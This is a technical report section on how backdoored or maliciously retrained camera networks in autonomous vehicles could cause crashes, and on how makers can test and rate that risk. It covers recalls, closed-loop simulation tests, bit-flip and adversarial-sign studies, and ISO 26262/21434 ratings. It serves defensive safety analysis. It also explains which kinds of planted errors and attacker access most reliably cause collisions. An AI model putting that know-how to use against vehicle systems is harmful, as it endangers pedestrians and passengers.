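The Tempe labels came from software that combined lidar, radar and camera data but relied mostly on the lidar, so the crash is not evidence about camera CNNs in particular. It does show that an attacker would not need to stop the system from detecting a pedestrian, because in a system designed this way, a label that kept changing could be enough to cause a collision.

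Motion prediction can fail for other reasons. In December 2023, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes the risk as incorrectly predicting another vehicle's motion. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* describes a similar fault in the robotaxi company Cruise's software, which could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles.

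A misclassification can also make an accident worse after the first impact. In October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but still hit the person. According to Cruise's report to NHTSA, its software wrongly classified this as a side collision and tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging the person forward. The software had misclassified a collision rather than an object, but as in Tempe, the error led to the wrong manoeuvre.

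### A stop sign read as a speed limit

If the network labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the autonomous car does not prepare to stop, and may accelerate if the supposed limit is higher than its current speed. People crossing the junction are most at risk, since they have reason to expect the car to stop. Another car crossing the junction could also hit the side of the autonomous car and injure its passengers.

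A single wrong label is unlikely to cause this. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², has to decide to stop about 55 m before the line. If it brakes hard, at 6 m/s², it can decide as late as 23 m before the line. To prevent the car from stopping in time, the false label therefore has to persist over the 32 m in between, or about 2.3 seconds. A sticker that works only at certain distances or angles may not fool the network for that long, although the outcome also depends on how the software combines labels from successive frames.

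If the map lists the stop sign, the car can stop even if the camera network mislabels the sign. If the map doesn't list it, the car may still detect crossing traffic and brake for it, but buildings or parked vehicles can hide that traffic until it is close. At 50 km/h, a car that first reacts to a stationary obstacle 15 m away hits it at about 35 km/h. At level 2, the driver can also brake, but has to notice that the car is not slowing down.

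Autonomous vehicles have also missed signs without being attacked. In six separate events in April 2026, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo does not say whether a neural network misread the signs or a later part of the software mishandled them.

A vehicle can break a traffic rule while its collision avoidance still works. In autumn 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped for school buses with flashing lights, then drove on too early because their software determined that they were in the way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 police citations but no collisions, and states that the vehicles could still detect and avoid people as they passed. A car that misreads a stop sign may have the same protection, unless the attacker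 has also made the network miss people in the junction.

### An object that is not there

When the network falsely detects a pedestrian on an empty road, the car may brake hard or swerve. Hard braking mainly endangers whoever is following closely, especially a cyclist or motorcyclist, but it can also injure the car's passengers.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 6 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. The car in front slows by 9 m/s during that time, and once both are braking, the difference in speed stays the same until one of them stops. If the second car was following one second behind, or about 14 m, it hits the first at about 32 km/h. It needs a gap of at least 1.5 seconds, or 21 m, to avoid a collision. Automatic braking in the following car would shorten the reaction time.

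Two recalls show that unnecessary braking can lead to such crashes. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States because their front camera software could make them brake earlier than drivers expected. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), Hyundai counts 376 reports about the system, including four crashes in which closely following vehicles hit a Hyundai from behind, with four alleged injuries. Hyundai attributed the problem to overly cautious tuning and not to the detection of a false object, but the driver behind faces the same unexpected braking in either case.

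The other recall, of 1,194 Cruise vehicles in August 2024, involved a fault closer to a false detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists several reasons for unexpected braking, including an erroneous response to "a perceived risk ahead". Three rear-end collisions had led to the investigation, but the report does not specify which reason applied to them. Cruise maintained that such braking was rare, and much rarer than with human drivers.

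In Chan and colleagues' tests, the easiest backdoor to plant was one that made the network detect a person who wasn't there, but it isn't necessarily the most dangerous. Most of Hyundai's reports involved no crash, and an attacker usually can't control how closely the car behind follows.

Makers can reduce unnecessary braking by requiring the same detection in several frames or confirmation from a second sensor. But either precaution can delay braking for a real pedestrian. Uber's one-second pause and the Ford software's limited response to radar alone were meant to prevent false alarms. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

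### Labels that keep changing

An attacker who only lowers the network's accuracy may not cause any one wrong label to last long. The danger is then that objects reach the planner late. Tracking software often passes an object to the planner only after it has been detected in several frames, because a single detection may be a mistake. A less accurate network takes longer to produce enough detections.

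In a simplified example, the camera supplies ten frames a second and the tracker accepts a pedestrian after three correct detections in a row. If the network has a probability $p$ of being right in each frame, independently of the others, the average number of frames the tracker needs is

$$N=\frac{1-p^3}{(1-p)\,p^3}$$

The table combines this delay with the braking calculation for a car at 50 km/h.

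| Correct in each frame | Average wait | Pedestrian visible from 40 m | Pedestrian visible from 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.3 s | Stops | Stops |
| 70% | 0.6 s | Stops | Hits at about 17 km/h |
| 50% | 1.4 s | Hits at about 20 km/h | Hits at about 44 km/h |

With 40 m of clear view, the car has enough room to compensate for the drop in accuracy from 97% to 70%, but with 30 m it doesn't. General accuracy loss is therefore most dangerous where people come into view late, such as between parked cars, and where the car is going fast for the distance it can see. These waits are averages, so some pedestrians will go undetected for longer. Mistakes in real video also tend to come in runs because consecutive frames look alike, so a pedestrian the network misses once is likely to stay missed for longer than the formula suggests.

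The Tempe crash shows another danger of unstable labels. A tracker that discards an object's earlier positions whenever the label changes may have the object in view for seconds without predicting its path. Keeping those positions lets the tracker follow a moving object even when its class is uncertain, and lidar and radar help in the same way. The maker also has a good chance of stopping this attack before anyone is hurt, because lost accuracy shows up in ordinary tests and as clumsy driving on the road.

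### Why one altered network affects every vehicle

Vehicles that run the same network share its mistakes from the day it is installed, whereas mechanical parts usually wear out at different times in different cars. All of Uber's Volvo test cars used the same driving system as the one that crashed in Tempe. After one low-speed collision, Rivian recalled 24,214 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect.

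When cars share the same errors, there is less chance that one will correctly read a sign that another misreads. Suppose three cars approach a stop sign marked with the trigger. If each has a different network that misreads the sign 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three misread it is one in a million. If all three run the same altered network and the trigger works on 90% of approaches, the chance is about 73%. Comparing the cars' labels would not reveal the problem, because they would mostly agree on the wrong one.

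A large fleet also turns a rare error into a frequent one. If a network misreads one stop sign in a million and a car passes 100 a day, that car makes the mistake about once in 27 years. A fleet of 3,000 such cars makes it about every three days. With a backdoor, the attacker can raise the rate further by putting the trigger where many of the cars pass.

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo vehicles drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo attributed this to the vehicles failing to recognise the construction zone, giving other hazards too much priority, or both. The June recall that followed covered all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway trips.

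The school bus fault came from a single software release, widely deployed by Waymo in mid-September 2025, that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The release had gone through Waymo's normal release process. The first known incident occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and a corrected version had reached all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks after the first incident.

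The update system that spreads a fault can also deliver the repair, but only once the maker has found the cause. The school bus fault appeared on ordinary roads and left a record of similar incidents for engineers to compare. A backdoor might leave no such record until the attacker used it, and by then every vehicle with the release could have it. The maker can still take the whole fleet off the road or limit where it drives before finding the cause, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving in May 2026.

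## Checking in simulation and on vehicles whether the hazard occurs

A manufacturer can use braking distances and past crashes to identify which wrong labels could be dangerous, but it needs a closed-loop test to find out whether a particular altered network causes a crash. In such a test, the network's outputs control a simulated or real vehicle, so an error changes where the vehicle goes and what its camera records next. Replaying recorded video cannot show these effects, because the recorded car brakes and turns at the same places whatever the network outputs.

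### Designing a closed-loop test

Suppose a manufacturer suspects that a sticker makes its network classify stop signs as speed limit signs. For the test scenario, the manufacturer fixes the junction, the car's speed, the distance at which the sign comes into view, the crossing traffic and whether the map lists the sign. It then runs the scenario with an unaltered network as the control and with the altered one, each with and without the sticker.

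| | Plain stop sign | Stop sign with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest network | How the car normally behaves | Whether the sticker alone is enough |
| Altered network | Whether retraining did damage that needs no trigger | Whether the backdoor causes the hazard |

The rest of the driving software has to stay the same in all four cases, and it should be the software the vehicle uses. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested adversarial examples on complete driving programs, called agents, from a public CARLA competition. It found that modules other than the neural networks could affect whether an attack worked.

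Testing with an object that resembles the trigger is a useful extra control because it shows how closely an object must match the trigger to activate the backdoor. In Shuai and colleagues' world model, the backdoor's success rate was 86.2% with the yellow delivery rider, 24.6% with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle.

A control run with the unaltered network is only informative if that network drives properly. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) examined 27 ready-made CARLA agents and found only one that stopped fully at stop signs and kept driving where there was none. A stop sign test on any of the others would have shown little. In *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) ran an unaltered agent 30 times on one difficult route, and it crashed 13 times. Without those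 runs, they could have blamed an attack for crashes that also happen without one.

Each case needs many runs, because small differences between frames can add up and change the course of the drive. Testers vary the starting position, weather and traffic, and use the same variations for both networks. After ten runs without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, by the exact form of the 3/n rule.

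Collisions are the plainest measure, but they may be too rare to compare. Time to collision also captures near misses:

$$TTC=\frac{d}{v-v_{ahead}}$$

Here $d$ is the gap to the object ahead, $v$ is the car's speed and $v_{ahead}$ is the object's speed in the same direction. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 20 m from a stationary lorry, would hit it in 1.4 seconds at that speed. The lowest value in each run shows how close the car came to a crash.

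Tests should count rule violations separately, because a car can commit one and still get a high overall score. *AD²* (2026) uses the CARLA competition's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for infractions. Including route completion prevents a car from scoring well by staying still. But the competition's factor for running a stop sign is 0.8, so a car that finishes its route and whose only infraction is running one stop sign still scores 80 out of 100.

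Simulators also leave out some difficulties of real driving. In the *AD²* tests, CARLA advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds and waited for the agent's output before each step, so a slow computer did not make the car brake late. Closed-track tests include such delays, along with real light and camera blur, but each run costs more and crashes are dangerous. A manufacturer can therefore search for failures in simulation and repeat the most serious ones on a track, with a dummy or a soft target in place of a person.

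### Driving with altered weights

Few researchers have tested altered networks by having them drive a simulated or real vehicle. In 2018, a steering network retrained by Liu, Ma and colleagues drove a simulated car off its track, but most recent backdoor studies do not include driving tests. *Safety2Drive* (2025) scores a backdoored object detector by its average precision. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a backdoored driving model by its answers to questions about road scenes. There seems to be no published closed-loop test from 2025 or 2026 of a maliciously retrained camera perception network.

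The nearest equivalent changes the weights without retraining. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested OpenPilot, an open-source level 2 system, in CARLA. They flipped two bits in the weights of its main network, which estimates the lane, the vehicle ahead and the path to drive. They had used recorded driving data to find the bits that most distorted this path in a chosen direction.

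The researchers combined four traffic situations with five kinds of error, such as accelerating or steering left, and ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 400 runs. Each run began with the car travelling at 35 mph (56 km/h), 50 m behind another vehicle.

| Weights | When they changed | Forward collisions | Side collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Never | 0% | 0% |
| Two random bits flipped | At a dangerous moment | 0% | 0% |
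| Two chosen bits flipped | At a random moment | 21.5% | 59% |
| Two chosen bits flipped | At a dangerous moment | 24.5% | 61% |

Each run ended at the first collision, so with the chosen bits, 80.5% of runs ended in a crash with random timing and 85.5% with deliberate timing. The choice of bits therefore mattered far more than the timing. The driver of a level 2 vehicle is supposed to step in, but would have had little time. When the error was purely in the steering, the crash followed the error by less than three seconds on average.

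The researchers repeated part of the test on a newer version of OpenPilot with a redesigned network. They tried only acceleration errors, in two of the traffic situations, and the car hit the vehicle ahead in 27.5% of runs. The unaltered version had no collisions.

These rates probably overstate what a concealed attack would achieve. Zhao and colleagues chose the bits to do as much damage as possible and activated them only during the drive, so the altered network never had to pass a maker's tests. OpenPilot's network also outputs a proposed path itself, so there is less software after it to correct a mistake than in a car where a separate planner receives labelled objects.

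Random damage does much less harm. Piazzesi and colleagues replaced one random weight in an agent that drives from a single camera. The agent still completed 16 of 20 runs (80%), even with replacement values as large as 10,000. The unaltered agent completed 96 of 120 runs (also 80%) in the same two simulated towns.

Overwriting the output of one random neuron was much more harmful. With values up to 1,000, the agent completed 4 of 20 runs, and with values up to 10,000 it crashed in all 20. A manufacturer that tests its vehicles only against random weight errors could therefore greatly underestimate an attacker who chooses the changes.

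### Lost accuracy and dangerous driving

Most other tests alter the camera's input rather than the network. They still help assess the risk of malicious retraining because they show how the rest of the vehicle responds to a wrong output.

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, asked whether a larger loss of detection accuracy means more dangerous driving. They attacked two detectors that locate objects in 3D from a pair of cameras, then passed the results to a path planner. For each setting, they used 600 recorded street scenes and had the planner keep its lane, move left or move right. The planned movement did not change later camera images, so the test was not a full closed loop.

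One attack made faint changes to every pixel. At its weakest, it cut one detector's average precision on the easiest objects from 70.94% to 21.99%. A stronger version brought precision close to zero, but the share of planned paths that led to a collision rose only from 0.7% to 0.9% when the car kept its lane and from 1.7% to 3.6% when it moved right.

A printed patch had the opposite effect on the other detector. When the researchers placed it in the part of the image where the car was heading, precision fell only from 56.47% to 47.82%, but the share of scenes in which the planner found a safe path ahead dropped from 95.3% to 54.7%. In most of the failures, the planner found no path. The collision rate rose from 1.1% to 4.7% of planned paths.

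The difference came largely from where the errors appeared. The faint changes mostly made the detector report false objects at the roadside, which lower precision but rarely block the car, whereas the patch put a false object in the car's path. The precision score also counts a box as wrong unless it overlaps the true box by more than 70%, so a slightly misplaced box may count as an error and still warn the planner of an obstacle.

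Zhang and colleagues conclude that precision and safety are "decoupled", but their results do not show that lost accuracy is harmless. Under the strongest pixel attack, the second detector's collision rate for moving right rose from 3.3% to 11.3%. A manufacturer should not take a small drop in accuracy as proof of safety or use a large drop to estimate how many crashes to expect.

### Stop signs the car remembers

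A car may react correctly even when its network misses an object in most frames. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five combinations of adversarial stop sign and detector. They filmed printed signs from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often each detector found them at each distance. They then simulated a car that detected the sign at those rates. The car used a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and standard controllers.

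Averaged over all distances, the attacks hid the stop sign in up to 71.2% of frames. No attack made the car run a stop sign it would otherwise have obeyed, in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). Most misses occurred at long range, before the car needed to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop, and one attacked detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m. The tracker was therefore still tracking the sign when the car had to start braking.

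The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that mattered. Against the YOLOv5 detector, the average share of missed frames rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, but the effect on driving was much greater. The car ran the sign in 80% of runs at 30 mph and in every run at 35 mph, compared with none before the redesign. At 25 mph, it ran the sign in only 10% of runs, even after a further adjustment. Across the attacks and speeds, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points.

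The car's settings also changed the results. With one pair of tracker settings, the original attack on YOLOv5 succeeded in half the runs at 35 mph when the car braked at 3.4 m/s², but in none when it could brake at 6 m/s².

In these tests, attacks on pedestrian detection led to hazards more often than attacks on stop sign detection. A patterned T-shirt from earlier research, which hides its wearer from detectors, led to a collision in about 47% of runs, and a redesigned version did so in 82%. Against YOLOv5, the original shirt caused no collisions at 25 mph but caused them in 60% of runs at 35 mph. The early stop sign results therefore do not justify dismissing missed detections in general.

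Cars on sale can keep a detected sign in memory for much longer than a tracker does. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States on a rooftop car park. They tried to prevent the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs, using stickers designed on publicly available detectors without access to the cars' networks. Of 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two prevented the same car from detecting the stop sign in all three runs.

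In a separate experiment, the researchers showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past its position. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly. One correct detection is enough for a car with such a memory, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to prevent every correct detection on the approach, while an attacker who wants the car to see a false sign may have to succeed only once. If each of five detection attempts independently has a 50% chance of being wrong, hiding a sign succeeds about 3% of the time and making the car see a false one succeeds about 97% of the time.

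The car park results have limits. Even if all three trials of a combination failed, its true success rate could be as high as 63%. The cars drove at 5 mph (8 km/h), which gave them over 20 seconds to recognise a sign from 50 m away, compared with under 4 seconds at 50 km/h. The researchers also judged success by the dashboard display, not by whether the car braked. Results probably vary between cars, since *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system under real driving conditions.

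### Small errors at the wrong moment

An attacker who chooses when to act can cause harm with errors that look like ordinary noise. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) tested this in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* with RoboTack, malware that alters the images sent from the camera to the driving computer. It shifts the apparent position of one vehicle or pedestrian slightly in each frame, so the tracker gradually predicts the wrong path. RoboTack uses a small neural network to choose when to start the attack and how long to continue it.

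The researchers ran about 2,000 simulations with Apollo, which also used lidar. RoboTack caused accidents in 299 of 568 runs (52.6%) and emergency braking in 640 of 851 (75.2%). In 131 control runs, they altered the paths of random objects at random times, which caused no accidents and three cases of emergency braking.

RoboTack needed to alter 14 consecutive frames to cause an accident when the target was a pedestrian and 48 when it was a vehicle. Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to Apollo's weaker detection of pedestrians. The simulator stopped whenever objects came within 4 m, so the researchers treated a safety margin below 4 m as unsafe. Some of the accidents may therefore not have involved contact.

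Small position errors also caused false braking in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026). Two simulated cars shared what their sensors detected, and one of them sent data with positions shifted by no more than half a metre. The other car braked unnecessarily on 9 of 12 roads where it had driven normally before the attack, and lost 52% of its speed within a second on average.

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched systematically for perception errors that cause a collision. Their program removes one vehicle at a time from all of the planner's input and notes which omissions cause a collision. It then finds the shortest omission that still causes the crash. Finally, it restores as many correct detections as it can without preventing the collision.

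The method found failures for two planners in several CARLA scenarios, even though the perception data scored well on standard quality measures. The failures were isolated, so small changes to the errors could make them disappear. An attacker would struggle to retrain a network to produce such an exact sequence of errors on the road. The search is more useful to a defender, who can find which vehicles the car must detect, and when, and then test a suspect network in those situations.

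### Patterned shirts and small robot cars

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tested whether pedestrians could make a car stop for a sign that was not there. They hid a stop sign pattern in a picture of a red flower and put the picture on the shirts of pedestrians at a junction in the CARLA simulator. They used Simlingo, the agent that had obeyed stop signs properly.

A single pedestrian never stopped the car in 10 runs, whether standing or walking. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the picture also failed to stop it when they stood still. When they walked alongside the car and stayed in view, it stopped in 5 of 10 runs. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that repeated sightings first slowed the car and then made a full stop more likely.

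The controls make it less clear how much the hidden pattern contributed. Two walking pedestrians with the plain flower stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and two in ordinary shirts stopped it in 1 of 10. With so few runs, the difference between five stops with the hidden pattern and three with the plain flower could easily be chance. The experiment supports the claim that errors need to last more strongly than the claim that the hidden pattern was necessary.

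Tests on real hardware are usually smaller. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, used small robot cars whose CNN picks a point on the track to steer towards. They ran ten trials per attack, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack. For comparison, they also ran trials without an attack and trials that went through the attack procedure without changing anything. They took their main measurements on one robot, at speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second.

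| Attack | Steering deviation | Loss of frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the network's output | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Repeatedly computing adversarial images | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| Projecting false lane lines onto the track | 0.27 | 4.0% |
| Delaying camera frames | Below 0.1 | 75.4% |

The attack that replaced the network's output most closely resembles malicious retraining, because in both cases the controller receives wrong output at normal speed. A monitor that checks only the frame rate would probably miss either attack. The adversarial image attack is harder to interpret because the robot's computer had to calculate the images, which slowed the whole system.

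The deviation is the distance from the robot's average steering in normal driving, and doesn't show whether the robot left the track. The robots had no second sensor to correct the camera. Nguyen and colleagues' results show that wrong outputs affect a simple vehicle's steering, but they don't provide a crash rate for a road car.

### Errors that last

Trackers and sign memories protect a car against brief errors, but a retrained network can make the same error in every frame. Suppose a tracker drops an object after $R$ missed frames in a row, and the network misses the object in each frame independently with probability $q$. The probability that it misses all of any given $R$ frames is $q^R$. Wang and colleagues' stop sign simulations included trackers with $R = 5$ and $R = 40$.

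| Missed in each frame | 5 misses in a row | 40 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | Less than one in a million |
| 90% | 59% | 1.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 45% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

An attack that hides an object in 70% of frames will almost never make the tracker that tolerates more missed frames lose the object, but a network that misses the object in every frame always will. If the network has missed the object since it came into view, the tracker never starts tracking it. Misses in real video tend to occur in consecutive frames, so the lower miss rates are more dangerous than they appear in the table.

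The bit-flip results fit this reasoning. Altered weights stay altered from frame to frame, and the car in Zhao and colleagues' study crashed in four out of five runs even when the change came at a random moment. RoboTack's short disturbances needed careful timing, and random ones caused no accidents. But the two studies used different driving systems and kinds of error, so they do not isolate the effect of persistence.

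A backdoor may not cause an error in every frame, because the network has to recognise the trigger. With physical markers, Dunnett and colleagues' altered detectors missed at most about 85% of signs. At that rate, the chance of five misses in a row is 44%, and the chance of 40 is about 0.15%. The sticker also looks smallest when the sign first comes into view. If the network reads the sign correctly from 50 m and recognises the sticker only at 25 m, a car that remembers signs for long enough may still stop.

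An attacker can avoid this problem with a class confusion that needs no trigger. If the network always classifies stop signs as speed limit signs, the memory never receives a correct label to keep and may preserve the wrong one. But ordinary class-by-class tests reveal this confusion, so the attacker has to choose between an error that is reliable on the road and one that is hard to find before release.

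Independent sensors or a map can still correct a persistent error, depending on how the software combines them with the camera's labels. Apollo's lidar did not prevent the RoboTack accidents. If one network processes all the sensor data, retraining it can affect how the car uses every sensor. To measure how much the other sensors protect the car, a maker can run the altered network with them on, then repeat the runs with each one switched off. If the car hits a pedestrian only when the lidar is off, its safety with that network depends on the lidar detecting the pedestrian and the planner acting on that detection.

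## Rating the risk with automotive safety and security methods

Even after a simulated crash shows that an altered network is dangerous, a carmaker must decide how much effort to spend on preventing the attack, because the same engineers also have to address other faults and attacks. Carmakers set these priorities with two methods. Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from the safety standard ISO 26262, rates hazards caused by malfunctions. Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, rates attacks.

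Suppose malicious retraining has made a driverless car's perception network label pedestrians as background. Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) gives this hazard its highest rating, regardless of who caused it. The rating from threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) depends on how the attacker got in, and can be near the bottom of the scale or at the top.

### The hazard in HARA

In HARA, the assessor assumes the malfunction has happened and rates its effect in a particular driving situation. Here the car is driving through a town at 50 km/h with a pedestrian in the road.

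Severity ranges from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or life-threatening ones that the victim may not survive). A car that classifies a pedestrian as background does not brake and hits them at full speed, so the rating is S3.

Exposure is rated from E0 to E4. E4 means the driving situation takes up more than 10% of driving time or comes up on almost every trip. A city robotaxi is near pedestrians for much of the day, so that situation is rated E4.

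Controllability, rated from C0 to C3, is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm. C3 means that fewer than 90% of them could avoid it. The rating here is C3 because the car has no driver and a pedestrian may not get out of the way in time.

ISO 26262 has a table that converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. The table follows a simple pattern. As long as none of the ratings is zero, the sum of their digits gives the level: 10 is ASIL D, the highest, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A lower sum gives "QM", which, as Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, explain, requires only the normal quality management process. For the retrained network,

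$$\text{S3, E4, C3:}\qquad 3+4+3=10\quad\Rightarrow\quad\text{ASIL D}$$

The same wrong label gets a lower rating in other circumstances.

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car in a town | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| Level 2 car in a town, if 90% to 99% of drivers would brake in time | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |
| Driverless car on a freeway, with pedestrians present less than 1% of the time | S3 | E2 | C3 | ASIL B |

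A maker that wants one safety goal to cover all the situations has to use the highest level assigned to any of them. The level 2 rating is also lenient, given how poorly some drivers supervise their cars.

Exposure describes only how often the car is in the driving situation, not how likely an attack is. How often a backdoor's trigger appears does not count towards exposure, because the trigger is part of what causes the malfunction, and the attacker decides how often it appears. An assessor who chose E1 because the trigger hardly ever appears would wrongly arrive at ASIL A.

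Under ISO 26262, assessors must also ignore how many vehicles carry the system. It therefore gets the same ASIL in a single test car as in a fleet of 4,000, although one altered network could endanger people around the whole fleet.

HARA takes place early in development, according to *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024). The maker can therefore assign ASIL D before training the network, and later retraining, legitimate or malicious, does not change the rating. ASIL D requires the standard's strictest development practices, but many of these suit hand-written software better than neural networks, whose millions of weights engineers can't review line by line as they would source code. In workshops with Swedish automotive experts, Borg and colleagues found that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature" of such networks.

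The standard's numerical target for ASIL D doesn't help assess the risk from an attacker either, because it covers only random hardware failures. These must defeat a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, two random bit flips caused no collisions, but two deliberately chosen ones usually did.

### The attack in TARA

TARA starts with an asset, in this case the network's weights, and the harm that would follow if somebody tampered with it. The assessor rates that harm as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The retrained network meets the standard's criterion for a severe safety impact, which *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on vehicle cameras, lists as life-threatening or fatal injuries.

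The assessor then works out the paths an attacker could take and rates the feasibility of each. ISO/SAE 21434 includes an example scheme that gives points for the time an attack takes, the expertise, product knowledge and equipment it needs, and the window of opportunity. More points mean a harder attack. Feasibility is high for a total of up to 13, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more.

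The table applies the scheme to three attackers. The standard sets the points for each level, but the levels assigned to each attacker are illustrative, and another assessor could dispute them.

| Factor | Insider at the supplier that trains the network | Outsider who alters a public training collection | Outsider who breaks into the maker's release servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
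| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Nothing left to find out: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 11 | 23 | 36 |
| Attack feasibility | High | Low | Very low |
| Risk value, with severe impact | 5 | 3 | 2 |

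The risk value runs from 1 to 5, and the last row uses the standard's example matrix. The pedestrian's injury is equally severe in the first and third columns. The value falls from 5 to 2 only because the outsider would need months to gain the access that the insider already has.

The insider could retrain the network in minutes, as Liu, Ma and colleagues did with a steering network. The table lists up to a month because the insider must also get the network past the maker's tests.

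Small differences in judgement can change these values. Some assessors would rate the insider's knowledge as confidential even though the insider already has it. That rating would add 7 points, making the feasibility medium and the risk value 4. If the break-in took less than a month, the third total would fall to 23 and the risk value would rise to 3.

ISO/SAE 21434 also includes a simpler scheme based only on how the attacker reaches the target. An attack over a network has high feasibility, and one that needs physical contact has very low. Under this scheme, the same internet break-in has a risk value of 5 instead of 2.

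When several attack paths lead to the same harm, an assessor can rate the whole threat by the most feasible path. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) draws the paths as a graph in which one step can be part of several attacks, and adds the countermeasures and consequences. On such a graph, this threat would stay at 5 even with stronger protection for the release servers, as long as the insider's path stayed open. The maker would then have to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it with someone else or knowingly accept it.

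The size of the fleet doesn't affect this rating either, because a severe safety impact means the same injuries whether one car or thousands could cause them. By contrast, EVITA, from an earlier European research project, has an extra severity class for fatal injuries involving several vehicles. DREAD, a general software security scheme, averages five scores, including one for the number of affected users.

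*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) uses DREAD to score the poisoning of a driving model at 3.8, compared with 3 for faking a sensor's identity. The scores need checking, because an attack on the car's modem gets 2.6 although its five ratings average 3.2.

### A workflow that leaves out the training pipeline

HARA and TARA can also share their first steps. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, April 2026) proposes a combined workflow for cars at level 3 and above. Safety and security engineers define the system together, identify hazards and threats side by side, rate them separately and compare the resulting goals.

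The researchers apply the workflow to five weaknesses of neural networks, one of which is a lack of robustness to manipulated data. For this weakness, they consider an attacker who uploads manipulated images to a training dataset. They rate the impact as high and the feasibility as "High: easy injection", and recommend monitoring the integrity of the dataset. They rate the feasibility of another attack, a sticker that makes a network see an empty road, as only medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle.

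Yet Pavlitska and colleagues exclude the asset through which this attack would happen, the "model update and training pipeline". Of the six assets they list, they set aside this pipeline, the runtime environment, and the configuration and calibration data because network limitations do not directly affect them. This makes sense for a study of weaknesses inherent in neural networks, but it removes the most important part of the system for malicious retraining. Although the analysis still includes poisoned images as a threat to the network's behaviour, its table has no row for a supplier's employee who changes the weights or an intruder who replaces a release.

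A manufacturer could still use the workflow if it put the pipeline back on the list of assets and rated each way into it separately. It would also need more detailed ratings, because Pavlitska and colleagues use high, medium and low without showing points for time, expertise or access. They acknowledge that the ratings reflect their own judgement.

### Whether poisoning is easy

Experiments support the "easy injection" rating for only some attacks. Hapuarachchi and colleagues' error-minimising attack needed almost the whole dataset, but Oyama and colleagues' backdoor and the billboards in *Bait and Switch* needed only a small part.

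These results show what poisoned data does once it is in the training set, but not how hard it is to get it there, because the researchers controlled their own datasets and did not have to get past a carmaker's checks. Uploading images may also not be enough to make a network miss pedestrians, since Chan and colleagues' method depends on altered labels.

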